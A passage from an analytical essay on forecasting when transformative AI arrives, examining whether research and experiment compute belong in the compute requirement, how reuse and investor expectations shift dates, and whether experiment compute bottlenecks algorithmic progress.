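The last row also assumes that growth continues until the forecast date, which is doubtful. GATE limits the world's usable compute to 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year, which is what chips of the highest theoretically possible efficiency could perform with 1% of the solar energy reaching Earth. At that limit, evolution's 10⁴¹ FLOP would take 500 years, so better algorithms would have to supply much of the increase in effective compute.

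Crox's other change to Davidson's model gives a rough check on the formula. AI in 2024 already seemed able to do a few percent of AI research, so Crox lowered the requirement from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³², a factor of 5,000. The interactive version of the model started with growth of about 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate the formula predicts a date 9.3 years earlier. In the model, the date moved about eight years, from 2040 to 2032. The formula can't match the model exactly because, in the model, AI helps with research and growth speeds up along the way.

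The delay depends on the growth rate around the date of arrival. In Davidson's median case, the last four orders of magnitude take three years, or about 21-fold growth a year, so a factor of ten causes a delay of only nine months. If spending reaches a ceiling first, as it can in Cotra's model, further growth comes only from cheaper chips and better algorithms. If hardware value for money doubles every two and a half years, making up a factor of ten would take more than four years with Cotra's slow algorithmic progress, or 1.7 years with threefold algorithmic progress.

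Recent evidence suggests that growth is speeding up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) start from METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. The figure is uncertain, since METR would not be surprised by a total acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If the figure applies to effective compute, a factor of ten now causes a delay of only about seven months. Assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect that some time in 2027 a company will probably have AI researchers that it would rather keep than the best human researchers working without AI.

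### When the delay disappears

These delays arise only if the forecaster adds research to the requirement and leaves the budget as it was. Suppose a final run costs $1 billion and the research behind it $9 billion. Charging the research to the model multiplies the requirement by ten. But a company that can afford the run in this example also spends ten times as much in total. If the forecaster counts that whole budget, the date becomes

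log(10Q ÷ 10E) ÷ log g = log(Q ÷ E) ÷ log g

and the delay is gone. The same thing happens when a forecaster calibrates the requirement on existing models. If research multiplies both the measured cost of today's models and the predicted cost of the future one by ten, the distance between them stays the same.

The two factors cancel only if research keeps the same share of compute. Let k₀ be today's ratio of total R&D compute to final-run compute, and k₁ the ratio when the transformative model arrives. A forecaster who extrapolates total R&D compute and assumes that the ratio stays constant will be wrong by

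log(k₁ ÷ k₀) ÷ log g

years. If the final run's share of the total fell by half, the model would arrive about six months later than forecast at the slower growth rate, or three and a half months later at the faster one.

The ratio of R&D compute to training-run compute could also fall. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the leading company will come to use 35% of its compute for experiments, 20% for synthetic data and 5–10% for running AI researchers. Training runs and external deployment appear to get 20% each. Excluding deployment, R&D would use about four times as much compute as the training runs, compared with 10.4 times at OpenAI in 2024. Applying OpenAI's 2024 ratio to this company would put the date five to nine months too late. The projection is part of a scenario, so it only illustrates how much the ratio might change.

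Some of the growth since 2020 also came from a change in how companies use their chips. Crox's comparison includes the length of training runs, which Cotra and Davidson ignored. When a company trains its largest model for longer, it has less chip time for experiments, smaller models or customers. This raises the growth rate only temporarily, because the final run can't use more than all of the company's compute.

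Moving compute toward experiments slows the growth of the largest run but speeds up software progress. If a company raises research from 80% to 90% of its R&D compute, its final run immediately shrinks by half. Its experiment compute grows by an eighth, which raises throughput by at most 8% under the AI Futures model's exponent. If software had been improving threefold a year, the faster progress would take at least about eight years to make up for the smaller run. OpenAI nevertheless used about 90% of its R&D compute outside final runs. The model may understate the value of experiments, but many of OpenAI's experiments also served other products and later models.

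### Which costs belong in the requirement

Charging all one-time costs to the first system makes sense for a project that has to pay for everything before it succeeds. A secret government programme, for instance, might sell no products and have to develop most of its own methods. It would need to fund every failed run and trial model, so R + P + m would be the right total. But hardly any project starts from nothing, since even a secret one can read published papers, hire experienced researchers and download open weights. A timeline model that uses this total also has to compare it with what the project can spend over several years, whereas most timeline models compare the requirement with one training run.

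Evolution's search belongs in the requirement only to the extent that researchers have to repeat it.

A forecaster can instead charge the research to the field as a whole. This makes sense for research that customers of earlier products have already paid for. Much of the $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent outside its final training runs in 2024 supported products such as GPT-4o and Sora, whose customers covered some of the cost. The company can use what it learned in a later model without paying for the research again.

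A forecaster could mistakenly deduct the same research twice. Suppose that in 2020 a transformative model would have taken 10³² FLOP, nearly all of it to search for a better learning algorithm. Other developers then complete 90% of the search, which leaves 10³¹ FLOP. A forecaster could get this figure by including only the remaining search in the total, or by counting the earlier research as a tenfold improvement in algorithms. Doing both gives 10³⁰ FLOP and a date that is 1.0 to 1.8 years too early.

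A forecaster can count both the compute used in experiments and the improvement they produce, because the developer uses that compute to get the improvement. But it is a mistake to reduce the compute requirement twice for the same discovery.

A timeline model can leave out research when its requirement and budget both cover only the final run. Cotra's formula for the neural network anchors describes a single run, and the growth rates in Crox's review also apply to the largest runs, so a forecaster comparing the two has no reason to add research (R) to either side. Leaving it out is also the most practical choice, because outsiders know much more about final runs than about experiments.

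But a forecast can leave out research, give a reasonable date and still badly understate what a company would have to spend. Crox noticed this problem after learning how small a part of OpenAI's compute bill GPT-4.5 had been. The small share made the forecast's training runs more plausible, but the forecast could no longer show that a company could afford them, because the total bill would be far larger. At OpenAI's 2024 ratio, a company that needed a $10 billion final run would spend $104 billion on R&D compute in total. If investors would provide only $50 billion, the final run would have to cost less than $5 billion, and the company could not afford the run it needed for another four to seven months. A forecaster who leaves out research therefore needs to check the total against what investors might pay.

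### Past and future reuse

Reusing past work lowers what a developer still has to pay. For research, timeline models already include this saving as algorithmic progress, so subtracting it separately would count it twice.

Reusing earlier pretraining affects who can build a model more than when the first one becomes possible. DeepSeek's R1 project cost about a twentieth as much as its V3 base, but someone had to pay for V3 first. If an existing base supplied 95% of the compute a transformative model required, a developer could afford to train that base only a few weeks before it could afford to train the whole model.

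Reusing old weights could help a developer add together the training budgets of several years. GATE takes this to the limit, because C_T includes all the compute ever allocated to training, as if no developer had ever discarded a base. If the yearly allocation grows by a factor g, then

all training so far ÷ training in the last year = 1 ÷ (1 − 1/g)

The ratio of all training to date to the latest year's training is 1.4 if training grows 3.6-fold a year and 1.1 if it grows 10.7-fold. Compared with training a model from scratch within a year, perfect reuse of earlier training would bring the date forward by three months in the first case and two weeks in the second. The paper's argument that recent training dominates the total is therefore sound while growth is fast. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, the ratio would be 3 and perfect reuse would bring the date forward by 2.7 years. Developers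 would then have a strong reason to keep old base models, if new architectures allowed it.

Future reuse can't lower the first system's requirement, just as later births couldn't make the first human brain appear any earlier. Expected reuse can still bring the date forward by persuading investors to spend more. Suppose they think a project has a probability p of success and would lead to N derived models, each earning v after its own costs. Ignoring interest and attitudes to risk, they would pay up to

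p × N × v

for the research and the base. If they come to expect twice as many models with the same average earnings, the justified budget doubles. When expected profit is what limits spending, this brings the date forward by about six months at 3.6-fold growth or three and a half months at 10.7-fold growth. N therefore belongs on the budget side of a forecast, where a higher number raises what the developer can afford.

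Doubling the budget may not double the compute. GATE assumes that the cost of adding chips rises more than quadratically when the industry expands quickly, because new factories take years to build and a few suppliers make essential equipment. If cost rose with the square of the number of chips, twice the money would buy only 1.4 times as many, and the date would move half as far as it would if compute doubled. A single company might outbid its competitors for existing chips, but the whole industry couldn't.

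The timeline models treat these expectations differently. GATE's planner knows how useful AI will be and invests for the good of society, so it counts the benefits to every future user. A real company can't charge a competitor who copies its recipe or secretly distils its model, so it will invest less. GATE has an optional setting that accounts for this by making the planner ignore part of the wider benefit of research. Davidson's model doesn't calculate profits, which Davidson considered a significant weakness. Instead, spending rises faster once AI can do enough work to make its economic potential obvious.

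Forecasters who extrapolate actual spending already include some expected reuse, because investors had future products in mind when they paid for today's data centres. Raising the budget again for those products would count them twice. An adjustment makes sense only if investors are likely to change their expectations, for example after a new model earns much more than they had predicted.

Nothing similar happened in evolution, because the billions of people who would later use the human brain could not contribute resources to speed up the search that produced it.

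### Do experiments have to grow with the largest runs?

The calculations so far treat research as a cost that a company can allocate freely. But if useful experiments must be a fixed fraction of the size of the largest run, a training run ten times larger requires ten times as much research, and R becomes a recurring cost of each new generation of models.

Tests of new architectures give this view some support, because changes that helped smaller models often failed on larger ones. But µTransfer found good settings for a large model through cheap experiments on a small one. The answer probably depends on what researchers are testing. They can choose a learning rate on a small model, but the benefits of a new form of reinforcement learning may appear only in a capable one.

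One argument against a bottleneck is that progress hasn't slowed over the past decade. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run should have fallen. If progress depended on those experiments, it should have slowed.

However, what the leading companies can afford matters more than the world total. A company that moves from training a $1 million model to a $100 million one can still run 500 experiments at a thousandth of the new model's size if its research budget also grows 100-fold. OpenAI's accounts suggest that this is roughly what happened. Its $4.5 billion of other R&D in 2024 would have paid for more than a thousand runs at a hundredth of GPT-4.5's estimated cost, or 11 at full size. The history doesn't show how fast algorithms would improve if research budgets stopped growing,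 because the leading companies' budgets have kept growing.

The question matters most if AI systems take over research while the number of chips stays the same, because a company could then have far more researchers but no more compute for them to use. Forethought, a research organisation, identified two main obstacles in this case in 2025. Fixed compute limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation of models could take months. Forethought concluded that these would slow progress but might not stop it from accelerating.

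A second 2025 report from Forethought estimated r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each improvement in AI researchers leads to a faster one, even without new chips. After adjusting for compute bottlenecks, the report arrived at a median of 1.2 and gave about a 60% chance that progress would at first accelerate. Its range for r, from 0.4 to 3.6, extends far on both sides of 1, so whether progress would accelerate remains an open question.

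If software progress depended on experiment compute alone, AI researchers couldn't speed it up without more chips, and a slowdown in chip supply would slow both physical compute growth and algorithmic progress. Physical compute has recently grown 3.6-fold a year while algorithms improved threefold. Suppose that research compute also grew 3.6-fold a year and caused all of the algorithmic progress. If both kinds of compute then grew only twofold a year, algorithms would improve about 1.8-fold a year instead of threefold. A tenfold increase in the requirement would then delay the date by 1.8 years, compared with 1.3 years if algorithms still improved threefold.

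The AI Futures model falls between these extremes. In its simulations, better AI coders help less and less as the company runs short of experiment compute, although better research taste can still get more out of each experiment. Lifland suggested in December 2025 that companies with an enormous supply of AI labour could move toward research that needs less compute, a shift the model leaves out.

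The acceleration reported in November 2026 is some evidence that the bottleneck is weaker than the group had assumed. Less than three months earlier, the chance that AI would speed up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November was less than 4% in even the group's most aggressive forecast. Lifland and colleagues could not settle on an explanation, and the model could also have been wrong about how good AI had become at coding or choosing experiments. Their calculation also depends on METR's estimate for one company.

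If small experiments are enough, companies can put more of their compute into final runs. But if a company started from OpenAI's 2024 proportions and moved every chip from research to the final run, the date would come forward by at most 1.0 to 1.8 years, and the company would have no compute left for improving its algorithms.
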